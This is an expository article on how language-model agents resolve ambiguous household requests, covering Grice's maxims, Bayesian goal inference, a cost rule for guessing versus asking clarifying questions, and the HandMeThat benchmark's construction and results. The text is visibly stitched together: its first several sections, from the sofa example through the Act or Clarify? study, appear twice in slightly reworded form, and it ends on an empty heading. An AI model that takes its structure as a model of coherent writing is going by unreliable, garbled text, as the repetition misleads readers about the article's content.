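# Inferring intent before acting on ambiguous household requests to language-model agents

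## Ambiguous requests at home and three ways to answer them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to choose actions such as commands to a robot arm, settings for a thermostat or steps in a recipe. At home, such agents take requests in ordinary speech, which leaves things out. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A person tidying a room puts several books into a box, one by one, then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?"

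Suppose a book and a coat are both on the sofa. Someone who had watched her would reach for the book, but a person who had just walked in would have to guess or ask.

Her overall goal is to have all the books in the box. The requested task, which is what she wants the robot to do now, is to hand over one book. The referent of "that" is the object she means. A robot can be right about the overall goal and still fail at the requested task, for instance by handing her the wrong one of two books on the sofa.

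### Why speakers leave things out

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), a benchmark of unclear household requests, gives two reasons why people say too little. The speaker assumes that the robot already knows her goal, and she weighs accuracy against the effort of speaking.

The idea that good talk is economical owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which people contribute what the shared purpose requires at each stage. Under Quantity, he asked speakers to be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Manner, he asked them to avoid ambiguity and be brief, among other things. Those two can conflict, and a speaker who says "pass that" chooses brevity.

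Grice saw talk as a kind of purposeful behaviour and compared it to helping someone with a practical task. If I need four screws while mending a car, I expect you to hand me four, "rather than two or six". If I am mixing a cake, I do not expect you to hand me a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later. In both examples, the helper works out what is useful from the stage the job has reached, and the robot by the sofa has to do the same.

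Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, use Grice's maxims to sort unclear instructions. Incomplete instructions violate Quantity because they omit something the agent needs, and ambiguous ones violate Manner because they allow several readings. Whether a request is incomplete, however, depends on the listener. For a partner who has watched three books go into the box, "pass that from the sofa" may contain exactly as much information as Quantity requires. It is incomplete only for a listener who did not watch, or who watched but drew no conclusion.

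### What can be missing

The most obvious detail a household request can leave out is which object the person means. *Take That for Me* (2025), a paper on robots for daily-life support, deals with requests such as "Bring me that", which give neither the kind of object nor its appearance, and proposes that the robot ask for clarification. A request that names the object can still be ambiguous. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples. Adding a location may not help either, because the meaning of a phrase like "to the left of" changes with the point of view.

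Some requests make the object clear but not the destination or the amount. "Deliver this glass to another room" doesn't specify which room, and "Clean this table thoroughly" doesn't specify how much cleaning is enough. Sun and colleagues call the glass request ambiguous, because it has several distinct readings, and the table request vague, because "thoroughly" has no sharp boundary. An agent can list the rooms and compare them, but thoroughness is a matter of degree, and a nearly right amount may be enough. The action can also be unclear. "Deal with the cup", an example from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

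Preferences are harder to infer from a scene. Wan and colleagues imagine someone packing a picnic that needs one more piece of fruit. Any fruit completes the picnic, but she may want apples today rather than bananas, and her actions so far may not reveal this. Under the labelling guide for *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, a robot should always ask about preferences. The guide suggests imagining that the instructions come from a stranger. It does not count whether to wash the vegetables for a salad as a preference, since general knowledge answers that question.

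A request can leave out the person's overall goal even when it is clear what every word refers to. In a grid game that Saad and colleagues use, a person walks up to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" She seems to want a gem that lies behind the red door and then a yellow one. An agent that fetches only the red key does what she said but leaves her stuck at the yellow door, while an agent that infers she wants the gem brings both keys.

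A robot can be uncertain because of what it cannot see, even when the request is clear. If a person asks it to pick up a toy car from under the table and it cannot see the car, it should move and look rather than ask for more detail.

### Carrying out the words, inferring first, or asking

An agent given an ambiguous request has three broad options. Literal execution means choosing actions from the words and the visible scene alone, without modeling what the person is trying to achieve. An intent-first method produces an explicit statement of what the person wants, or a probability distribution over the possibilities, before choosing actions. The third option is to ask the person a clarifying question and act on the answer. The options combine easily, since an agent needs some idea of the possible readings to ask a good question.

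Researchers use "literal" loosely, which affects what their comparisons mean. Saad and colleagues apply it to agents that lack conversational context and fail on unclear instructions. The word could also describe an agent that picks anything fitting the request's wording. HandMeThat, by Wan and colleagues, defines the set of concrete goals that satisfy a request. For "bring me the plate on the dining table", any plate on that table qualifies, and an agent that picked one at random would be literal in this sense. A model that maps text directly to actions differs from both. The direct models in the FISER study, the source of the sofa example, receive the record of the person's earlier actions along with her words, and lack only a separate step that names her intention. If an intent-first method beats such a model, the gain comes from that extra step, whereas part of its gain over an agent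 that never saw the books go into the box comes from having seen the person's earlier actions.

The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent does what the benchmark records as the person's true request.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal inference means estimating a person's overall goal from her actions, her words or both. One form of it, inverse planning, asks which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the idea in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

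P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. Baker and colleagues get the likelihood from a model of planning in which people mostly take efficient steps towards their goals but sometimes make errors. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives each goal a weight, and dividing that weight by the sum of all the weights gives the goal's posterior probability.

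We can work through the sofa example with invented numbers. Suppose the person is either boxing up her books and wants the book from the sofa, or packing for a cold weekend away and wants the coat. Suppose also that weekend packing is more common in this house, so its prior is 0.7 and the prior for boxing up books is 0.3. Each item she puts in the box is a book with probability 0.9 if she is boxing up books, and 0.3 if she is packing for the weekend.

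| Books seen going into the box | Weight of "boxing up books" | Weight of "packing for a weekend" | Probability of "boxing up books" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.243 | 0.063 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.2187 | 0.0189 | 0.92 |

Before she moves, the coat is the better bet. After three books, the robot should hand over the book, with a 0.92 chance of being right. The request itself may also be evidence, which the 0.92 does not include. If there were books all over the room and only one coat, she could have said "the coat", and the fact that she did not makes the book more likely.

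The example also shows that the method has three requirements. The true goal has to be on the list, or the calculation will pick the best wrong goal. The actions have to be more likely under some goals than others. Baker and colleagues mention a cook sent for two raw eggs, which serve a frittata and a soufflé equally well, so the errand doesn't change the relative odds of the two dishes. Finally, the goal has to stay the same. Someone who has just packed her last book may have moved on to the coats, in which case the three books are no longer good evidence of what she wants.

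There is some evidence that people reason in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues had 16 participants watch a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked points and rate, at various moments, where it was heading. When the path suited two destinations about equally, participants rated them about equally likely. Once the dot was a step or two past the obstacle, the ratings usually favoured one destination clearly. The model that best matched the ratings allowed the dot's goal to change on the way. However, participants could see every possible destination marked on the screen, whereas someone inferring a person's goal in a living room has no such list.

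Many agents act only on the most probable goal in the posterior, while a system called CLIPS weighs several possible goals.

### When a guess beats a question

A posterior of 0.92 does not by itself tell the robot whether to hand over the book or ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong action, and c the cost to the person of a question. A right action costs nothing. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the answer settles the matter. So guessing is better when

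(1 − p)L < c

Wrong guesses and questions can be compared by how many seconds of the person's time they take, again with invented numbers. If the robot brings the coat by mistake, she waits 20 seconds while it goes back. A question takes 5 seconds. With p at 0.92, guessing wastes 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 seconds on average, less than the 5 seconds a question takes, so the robot should pass the book without asking. If a robot is equally sure which of two things on the sofa its owner wants thrown out, but replacing an item thrown out by mistake would take the equivalent of 600 seconds, guessing wastes 0.08 × 600 = 48 seconds on average, so the robot should ask.

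Rearranged, the rule is to guess when p is above 1 − c/L. That threshold is 0.75 for passing the book and about 0.992 for throwing something out, so the two requests need different confidence thresholds. With the figures in the table, a robot asked to pass something should ask for clarification after seeing one book and guess after seeing two.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a more general version of this reasoning for LookOut, a program that offered to make calendar entries from email. LookOut compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, which gave one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting. The inequality above is the special case in which someone has already asked for help, so doing nothing is not an option, and a question is equally inconvenient whatever the answer.

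People already follow the rule in part. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants to imagine instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and to rate their likely responses from 0 to 100. Across scenarios, a little uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty did not raise it further. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. Participants were also less inclined to ask "which" than "how" or "when". Because these are ratings of imagined situations, I would not use them to calculate exactly how people weigh uncertainty against stakes, but they suggest that people react more strongly to uncertainty.

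## Ambiguous requests at home and three ways to answer them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, to choose actions such as robot-arm commands, thermostat settings or recipe steps. At home, people make requests to these agents in ordinary speech and often leave things out. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. A person tidying a room puts several books into a box, one by one, then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?"

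Suppose a book and a coat are both on the sofa. Someone who had watched her would reach for the book, but someone who had just walked in would have to guess or ask.

Her overall goal is to have all the books in the box. The requested task is what she wants the robot to do now, which is to hand over one book. The referent of "that" is the object she means by the word. A robot can be right about the overall goal and still fail at the requested task, for instance if two books are on the sofa and she wants a particular one.

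### Why speakers leave things out

In *HandMeThat*, a benchmark of unclear household requests, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023) give two reasons why people say too little. Speakers assume that the robot already knows their goal, and they balance accuracy against the effort of speaking.

The idea that good talk is economical owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which people contribute what the shared purpose requires at each stage. Under Quantity, he asked speakers to be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. Under Manner, he asked them to avoid ambiguity and be brief, among other things. Avoiding ambiguity can conflict with being brief, and a speaker who says "pass that" chooses brevity.

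Grice saw talk as a kind of purposeful behaviour and compared it with people helping each other with practical tasks. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects the helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six". Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be useful later. The helper works out what is useful from the stage the job has reached, and the robot by the sofa has to do the same.

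*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) uses Grice's maxims to sort unclear instructions. Incomplete instructions violate Quantity because they omit something the agent needs. Ambiguous instructions violate Manner because they allow several readings. But whether a request is incomplete depends on who is listening. "Pass that from the sofa" may give enough information to a partner who has watched three books go into the box. It is incomplete only for a listener who did not watch, or who watched and drew no conclusion.

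### What can be missing

The most obvious ambiguity is which object the speaker means. *Take That for Me* (2025), a paper on robots for daily-life support, deals with requests such as "Bring me that", which give neither the kind of object nor its appearance, and proposes that the robot ask for clarification. Naming the object may not be enough. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Pick up the apple on the table", which is ambiguous when there are several apples. Giving a location may not be enough either, since phrases such as "to the left of", an example from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), can refer to different things from different points of view.

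Sometimes the object is clear but the destination or the amount is not. "Deliver this glass to another room" doesn't specify which room, and "Clean this table thoroughly" doesn't specify how much cleaning is enough. Sun and colleagues call the glass request ambiguous, because it has several distinct readings, and the table request vague, because "thoroughly" has no sharp boundary. An agent can list the rooms and compare them, but thoroughness is a matter of degree, so a nearly right amount may be acceptable. The action can also be unclear. "Deal with the cup", another example from *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

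Preferences are harder to infer from a scene. Wan and colleagues imagine someone packing a picnic that needs one more piece of fruit. Any fruit would complete the picnic, but she may want apples today rather than bananas, and her actions so far may not reveal this. Under the labelling guide of *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, a robot should always ask about preferences, as if the instructions came from a stranger. The guide does not treat washing the vegetables for a salad as a preference, since general knowledge is enough to decide it.

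A request can leave out the overall goal even when it is clear what every word refers to. In a grid game that Saad and colleagues use, a person walks up to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" She seems to want a gem that lies behind the red door and then a yellow one. An agent that fetches only the red key does what she asked but leaves her stuck at the yellow door, while an agent that infers she wants the gem brings both keys.

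A robot can be uncertain even when the request is complete. If someone tells it to pick up a toy car from under the table and it cannot see the car, it should move and look, because the person has already given it enough information.

### Carrying out the words, inferring first, or asking

An agent that faces such a gap has three options. It can use literal execution, choosing actions from the words and the visible scene alone, without modeling what the person is trying to achieve. It can use an intent-first method, which states explicitly what the person wants, or gives a probability distribution over the possibilities, before choosing actions. Or it can ask the person a clarifying question and act on the answer. The options combine easily, since an agent needs some idea of the possible readings to ask a good question.

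Researchers use "literal" loosely, which affects how to read their comparisons. Saad and colleagues apply it to agents that lack conversational context and fail on unclear instructions. The word could also naturally describe an agent that picks anything fitting the words of the request. For HandMeThat, Wan and colleagues defined the set of concrete goals that satisfy a request. Any plate on the dining table satisfies "bring me the plate on the dining table", so an agent that picked one at random would be literal in this second sense.

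A model that maps text straight to actions is a different case. Wan and colleagues compared their intent-first method, FISER, with models that received the record of the person's earlier actions along with her words and lacked only a separate step that names her intention. If an intent-first method beats such a model, the gain comes from that step, whereas part of any gain over an agent that never saw the books go into the box comes from seeing the person's earlier actions.

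The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent does what the benchmark records as the person's true request.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal inference means estimating a person's overall goal from her actions, her words or both. One form of it, inverse planning, asks which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the idea in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

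P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has acted. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person had that goal. Baker and colleagues calculate the likelihood from a model of planning in which people mostly take efficient steps towards their goals but sometimes make errors. Multiplying the two factors gives each goal a weight, and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives that goal's posterior probability.

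The numbers in this sofa example are invented. The person is either boxing up her books and wants the book from the sofa, or packing for a cold weekend away and wants the coat. Suppose weekend packing is more common in this house, with a prior of 0.7 against 0.3 for boxing up books. Each item she puts in the box is a book with probability 0.9 if she is boxing up books and 0.3 if she is packing for the weekend.

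| Books seen going into the box | Weight of "boxing up books" | Weight of "packing for a weekend" | Probability of "boxing up books" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.243 | 0.063 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.2187 | 0.0189 | 0.92 |

Before she moves, the coat is the better guess. After three books, the robot should hand over the book, with a 0.92 chance of being right. That figure leaves out any evidence from her wording. If there were books all over the room and only one coat, she could have said "the coat", so her not saying it would make the book even more likely.

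The calculation depends on three conditions that may not hold in a real home. The list of possible goals has to include the true one, or the method will pick the best of the wrong ones. The person's actions have to fit some goals better than others. Baker and colleagues mention a cook fetching two raw eggs, which serve a frittata and a soufflé equally well, so seeing the cook fetch them does little to show which dish is planned. The goal also has to stay the same. Someone who has just packed her last book may have moved on to the coats, and the three books would then no longer show what she wants to pack next.

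People seem to reason in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues had 16 participants watch a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked points and rate, at various moments, where it was heading. In one pair of mazes, the early path suited two destinations equally well, and participants rated the two about equally until the dot moved one step past the obstacle. The model that best matched the ratings allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. However, participants could see every possible destination on the screen, whereas an agent in a living room has no list of what a person might want.

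After estimating how likely each possible goal is, some agents act only on the most probable one, while a system called CLIPS weighs several at once.

### When a guess beats a question

A posterior of 0.92 is not enough to decide between handing over the book and asking. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong action, and c the cost to the person of a question. A right action costs nothing. Guessing then costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c, provided that the answer settles the matter. So guessing is better when

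(1 − p)L < c

Again with invented numbers, the person waits 20 seconds if the robot brings the coat by mistake and has to go back, while a question takes 5 seconds of her time. With p at 0.92, guessing loses her 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 seconds on average, which is less than 5, so the robot should pass the book without asking. If a robot is also 0.92 sure which of two things on the sofa its owner wants thrown out, but replacing the wrong one would take 600 seconds, guessing loses the owner 0.08 × 600 = 48 seconds on average, and the robot should ask.

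The robot should guess when p is above 1 − c/L. This threshold is 0.75 for passing the book and about 0.992 for throwing something out, so the robot can't use the same one for both. Given the figures in the table, a robot that has seen only one book go into the box should ask before passing anything, but after seeing two it should guess.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described a more general version of this reasoning for LookOut, a program that offered to make calendar entries from email. LookOut chose between acting, asking and doing nothing according to their expected value, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. The inequality above is the special case in which the person has already asked for help, so doing nothing is not an option, and a question is equally inconvenient whatever she wants.

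People's own habits partly fit the rule. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 120 participants imagined instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and had them rate their likely responses from 0 to 100. Across scenarios, a little uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only 4 or 5 points. Participants were also less inclined to ask "which" than "how" or "when". Ratings of imagined situations can't establish exactly how people weigh uncertainty against stakes, but uncertainty clearly affected these participants' ratings more.

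In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold for language-model agents with a calculation of what each possible question is worth. They tested this method outside the home, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

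Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the idea to household tasks with a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a candidate question under each hypothesis and estimates how much that answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks only if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Even a question that would remove much uncertainty is not worth asking if every answer leads to the same action.

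Their household test was a simulated kitchen in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR, given the preferences of a set of known users as examples, satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users in that set and 56 per cent for new users. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked satisfied only about half. This is some evidence against AmbiK's rule that preferences always call for a question, although the agents differed in more than how often they asked. It also shows that the proviso in the inequality can fail. If an answer still leaves a probability q of acting wrongly, the expected loss from asking is c + qL, and guessing is better when (1 − p − q)L < c.

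Easy corrections also favour acting without asking, because they reduce L. A person who can say "no, the other one" loses little by a wrong guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, not household requests. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, while the totals for the other methods rose. Longer reasoning did not produce the same judgement about when to ask. With its reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini almost never asked for clarification, and its answers did not consistently improve.

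## HandMeThat: a benchmark of unclear requests for household help

To compare guessing, inferring and asking, researchers need requests whose true meaning is known. These are hard to collect from real households, because conversations rarely come with a record of where every object was, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the robot brought the right thing. Wan and colleagues avoided both problems by simulating the household. In HandMeThat, a program fills a home with objects and gives a simulated person a hidden goal. She works towards it for a while, then asks a robot for help. Because the program records what she meant, it can check automatically whether the robot did it.

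The robot receives only text: a description of the home, a list of the person's actions, and her request. It responds with text commands. Wan and colleagues published the benchmark in 2022 with 10,000 episodes and released a larger, revised version in 2023. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues ran GPT-5 and smaller models on the revised version in *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026).

### How an episode is made

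The program first sets up the home by putting objects in fairly plausible places, so a spoon may start in the dishwasher but not in the bathtub. Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum list 155 kinds of object in *Supplementary Material for HandMeThat*, and the average home contains 230 objects.

The person's overall goal, G, comes from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of 100 household activities that human annotators wrote out for robotics research. Wan and colleagues condensed these into 69 templates with blanks. The template for boxing up books, for example, requires a box that contains every paper product of a kind that the program chooses. Filling in the blanks gives more than 300,000 distinct goals.

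A planner then finds an efficient series of actions to reach the goal, and the program cuts it off at a random step. The full plan has 25 actions on average, and the human asks for help after about 15. She then picks a task to request, m, and a wording for it, u. She may want the robot to bring her an object, move one somewhere, or change an object's state, for instance by cleaning it.

The robot receives her actions so far and the wording u, but never G or m. In the fully observable setting it also gets a list of every object in the home. In the partially observable setting it sees only what is around it and has to open containers to look inside.

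The paper's main example takes place in a kitchen. A sliced apple and an open jar are on the table, a whole apple is in the refrigerator, and a knife and a bowl are in the sink. The person wants every apple sliced and in a jar:

∃y jar(y), ∀x apple(x) ⇒ sliced(x) ∧ in(x, y)

She puts the sliced apple in the jar, fetches the whole apple and sets it on the table. She is about to walk to the sink for the knife when the program stops her, with seven actions left in her plan.

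### How she chooses what to ask for

The simulated person prefers a task that saves her effort and takes few details to describe. Let V_G(s) be the number of actions she still needs to reach G when the home is in state s. A task such as "bring me something in the sink" has several concrete versions, one for each object that fits, and A(m) is the set of those versions. The utility of m is the number of actions it saves her on average if the robot picks a version at random:

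U_G(s, m) = V_G(s) − (1/|A(m)|) × Σ V_G(s′)

The sum runs over the versions in A(m), and s′ is the state of the home after the robot has carried out each one. With c(m) for the number of details in the task, the probability that she chooses it is

P(m | s, G) ∝ exp[β₁U_G(s, m) − β₂c(m)]

Wan and colleagues set β₁ to 3 and β₂ to 1.5, so saving one action makes up for two extra details. They give the utilities, details and scores of five candidate tasks in the kitchen. The last column follows from their scores if she can choose only from these five.

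| "Bring me…" | Actions saved (U) | Details (c) | Score (3U − 1.5c) | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the knife in the sink | 3 | 2 | 6 | 98.9% |
| something in the sink | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| an apple | −1 | 1 | −4.5 | under 0.01% |
| a sliced apple | −1 | 2 | −6 | under 0.01% |
| the bowl in the sink | −1 | 2 | −6 | under 0.01% |

Getting the knife saves her three actions, presumably walking to the sink, picking the knife up and walking back. Getting the bowl adds one, presumably because she has to put it down. "Something in the sink" could mean either, so its utility is 1, the average of 3 and −1. By the same formula, "a knife" would score 7.5, higher than everything in the table, since any knife would do. The full pool of tasks is larger than this.

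The probabilities also depend on how details are counted. Each detail counts as 1 in the example, but in the supplementary material more specific nouns count for more, with "food" as 1, "fruit" as 2 and "apple" as 3. Counted that way, she would ask for the knife in the sink about 82 per cent of the time and for "something in the sink" about 18 per cent.

### How she decides which words to leave out

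Once she has decided on the knife in the sink, she may leave any of the details out of her request, which can be as short as "Bring me that". HandMeThat chooses the wording with a Rational Speech Acts model, in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other. This type of model is associated with 2012 work by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman.

The model starts from a literal listener, L₀, who rules out tasks that don't fit the words and otherwise relies on how probable each task was beforehand:

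L₀(m | u) ∝ l(u, m) × P(m)

Here l(u, m) is 1 if every version of m fits the words u, and 0 otherwise. A speaker, S₁, then favours wordings that lead this listener to the right task and are short:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp[α(log L₀(m | u) − α′c(u))]

A more sophisticated listener, L₁, works backwards from the words to the task that would have led S₁ to say them:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

This is much like inverse planning, with words in place of actions. Speaker S₂ then chooses words for L₁, listener L₂ interprets S₂, and so on. HandMeThat uses the tenth speaker, with α = 2 and α′ = 1.

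The first round already shows why she leaves words out. Suppose the only tasks are the five in the table, and she can say "the knife in the sink", "the one in the sink" or "that". Even if she says only "that", the literal listener gives the knife a probability of 0.989, because it starts from the table's probabilities. Extra words would add almost nothing, so speaker S₁ says "Bring me that" about 87 per cent of the time and gives the full description less than 2 per cent of the time. In the paper's example, too, she says "Bring me that!" An agent that took the request literally would have more than 200 objects to choose from.

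### Four levels of difficulty

Wan and colleagues sort episodes by what a listener needs to know to work out m. The definitions compare A(m) with three other sets of concrete actions. A(u) contains every action that fits her words, and A(G) contains every action that would bring her closer to her overall goal. A(r) contains the concrete versions of r, the task to which the Rational Speech Acts listener assigns the highest probability given her words.

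| Level | Definition | What the robot needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | Her words | "Bring me the knife in the sink" |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | Her words and her goal | "Bring me the one in the sink", when the sink holds a knife and a bowl and only the knife helps |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | Her words, her goal and the reason she chose those words | "Could you pass that from the sofa?", when a book and a coat on the sofa would both help |
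| 4 | A(m) ⊂ A(r) | Information it doesn't have | "Bring me the fruit", when she wants an apple and any fruit would complete the picnic |

On Level 1, the robot can succeed by following the request literally. In the Level 2 example, that gives it a one in two chance of choosing the right object, but knowing the goal is enough to identify it. On Level 3, the book and the coat are both useful for the goal, so the robot also has to consider why she didn't just say "the coat". On Level 4, even the best interpretation of her words includes objects she wouldn't accept.

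### How people and programs did in 2022

Wan and colleagues tested two neural networks, a hand-written program and human players. One network, Seq2Seq, learned to copy expert demonstrations. The other, DRRN (Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network), learned by trial and error and received a reward only when it completed the task.

The hand-written program, called the heuristic agent, guessed an object that fit her words and was of the same kind as those she had already handled. Its advantages over the networks were that it had access to the exact state of every object and the logical form of the request, and that a built-in planner carried out its chosen actions. The human players used the text interface and, like the heuristic agent, could try only one object.

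These are the success rates on version 1 in the fully observable setting:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 92% | 80% | 36% | 16% |
| Heuristic agent | 94.9% | 28.1% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| DRRN | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

DRRN had 15 to 30 valid commands to choose from at each step, so it almost never reached a reward by chance and had little to learn from. Extra rewards for following the expert's first few steps didn't help.

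The heuristic agent's results are more informative about ambiguity. Its planner and knowledge of the home were equally good on every level, but its success rate fell from 95 per cent on Level 1 to 28 per cent on Level 2 because it often chose the wrong object. In the kitchen example, its rule would lead it to fetch an apple because the woman has been handling apples, but she needs a knife.

Human players did much better on Level 2 but poorly on Levels 3 and 4. They played only 25 episodes per level in each setting, so the 36 per cent on Level 3 is nine successes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 20 to 55 per cent. In the partially observable setting, they scored 76, 52, 20 and 8 per cent (two successes) on the four levels.

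### The oracle test

Seq2Seq may have scored low because it failed to infer what the person wanted, or because it inferred this correctly but couldn't carry it out. To measure how much the missing information mattered, Wan and colleagues also trained two variants of Seq2Seq with oracle information. One received the person's true overall goal in logical notation, and the other received the true requested task. They repeated the test in the 2023 update with version 2 of the dataset.

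| Version and setting | Oracle information | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fully observable | None | 22.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| | Overall goal | 17.9% | 10.4% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| | Requested task | 25.9% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 15.3% |
| 1, partially observable | None | 25.5% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| | Overall goal | 21.0% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| | Requested task | 22.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% | 13.4% |
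| 2, fully observable | None | 30.4% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| | Overall goal | 26.0% | 34.8% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| | Requested task | 69.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% | 31.6% |
| 2, partially observable | None | 30.4% | 31.2% | 16.4% | 12.0% |
| | Overall goal | 29.8% | 31.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| | Requested task | 29.8% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 28.4% |

On Levels 2 to 4, oracle information raised the success rate in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was a fall from 10.4 to 8.2 per cent on Level 2, a difference of five or six episodes out of 249. On these levels, knowing the requested task always helped more than knowing the overall goal. This is expected because a robot told that the person is bottling apples still has to work out what she needs next.

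At Level 1, by contrast, telling the robot the overall goal lowered success in all four settings, perhaps because her words already identified the object and the goal only added text to process. Telling it the requested task raised success when the robot could see everything and lowered it when it couldn't.

Wan and colleagues take the results as evidence that inferring goals helps to resolve ambiguous requests. I think the results from providing the overall goal support this better than the larger gains from providing the requested task. With version 2 fully observable, providing the requested task raised success by 39 points on Level 1, where requests were unambiguous, and by 38 points on Level 2, so much of the Level 2 gain may have come from getting the instruction in a tidier form. Providing the overall goal lowered success on Level 1 but nearly doubled it on Level 3, from 12.8 to 24.4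 per cent, as one would expect if it helped with ambiguity in particular.

It is also not entirely clear what the network received in version 2. The update uses "subgoal" both for the requested task and for a new label that gives the part of the overall goal she is working on, such as having all the books in a box. If the network received that label, it still had to work out which book she wanted.

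In version 1, Seq2Seq failed at least 84 per cent of the time on Levels 2 to 4 even when it was told which task the person was requesting, so working out the request was only part of its problem. A model that is better at carrying out tasks could gain much more from being told the task than Seq2Seq did.

### What changed in version 2

Version 1's training set had only about 120 episodes per goal, which gave a learning program little data to learn from. Some episodes were also impossible to solve, even for people. For example, if someone is packing fruit and a drink for a picnic and has handled only fruit so far, her actions don't show whether she will want milk or juice.

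For version 2, Wan and colleagues kept 25 of the 69 goal templates, all involving only picking things up and putting them somewhere. They kept only "bring me" requests and generated 116,146 episodes, roughly 5,000 per template. They also changed the rule for where to cut off the person's plan so that her earlier actions would better indicate what she wanted next.

Scores were higher in the fully observable setting, where human players reached 100, 80, 40 and 30 per cent on the four levels and the heuristic agent 100, 64, 39 and 29 per cent. Seq2Seq improved most on Level 2, from 6.8 to 28.8 per cent. Wan and colleagues found that it did well on a small number of goals, and Level 2 has many episodes with simple goals.

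In version 2, the heuristic agent, which fetches more of whatever she has been handling, did about as well as people on Levels 3 and 4. The new cut-off rule probably helped it by tying her next request more closely to her earlier actions. Removing goals that involve slicing, cleaning or heating probably helped too, since those goals require a tool she hasn't yet touched. The knife-and-apple episode, for example, could not occur in version 2. A model can therefore do fairly well on this version by learning to fetch more of the same, with little understanding of why she wants it.

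### What a score measures

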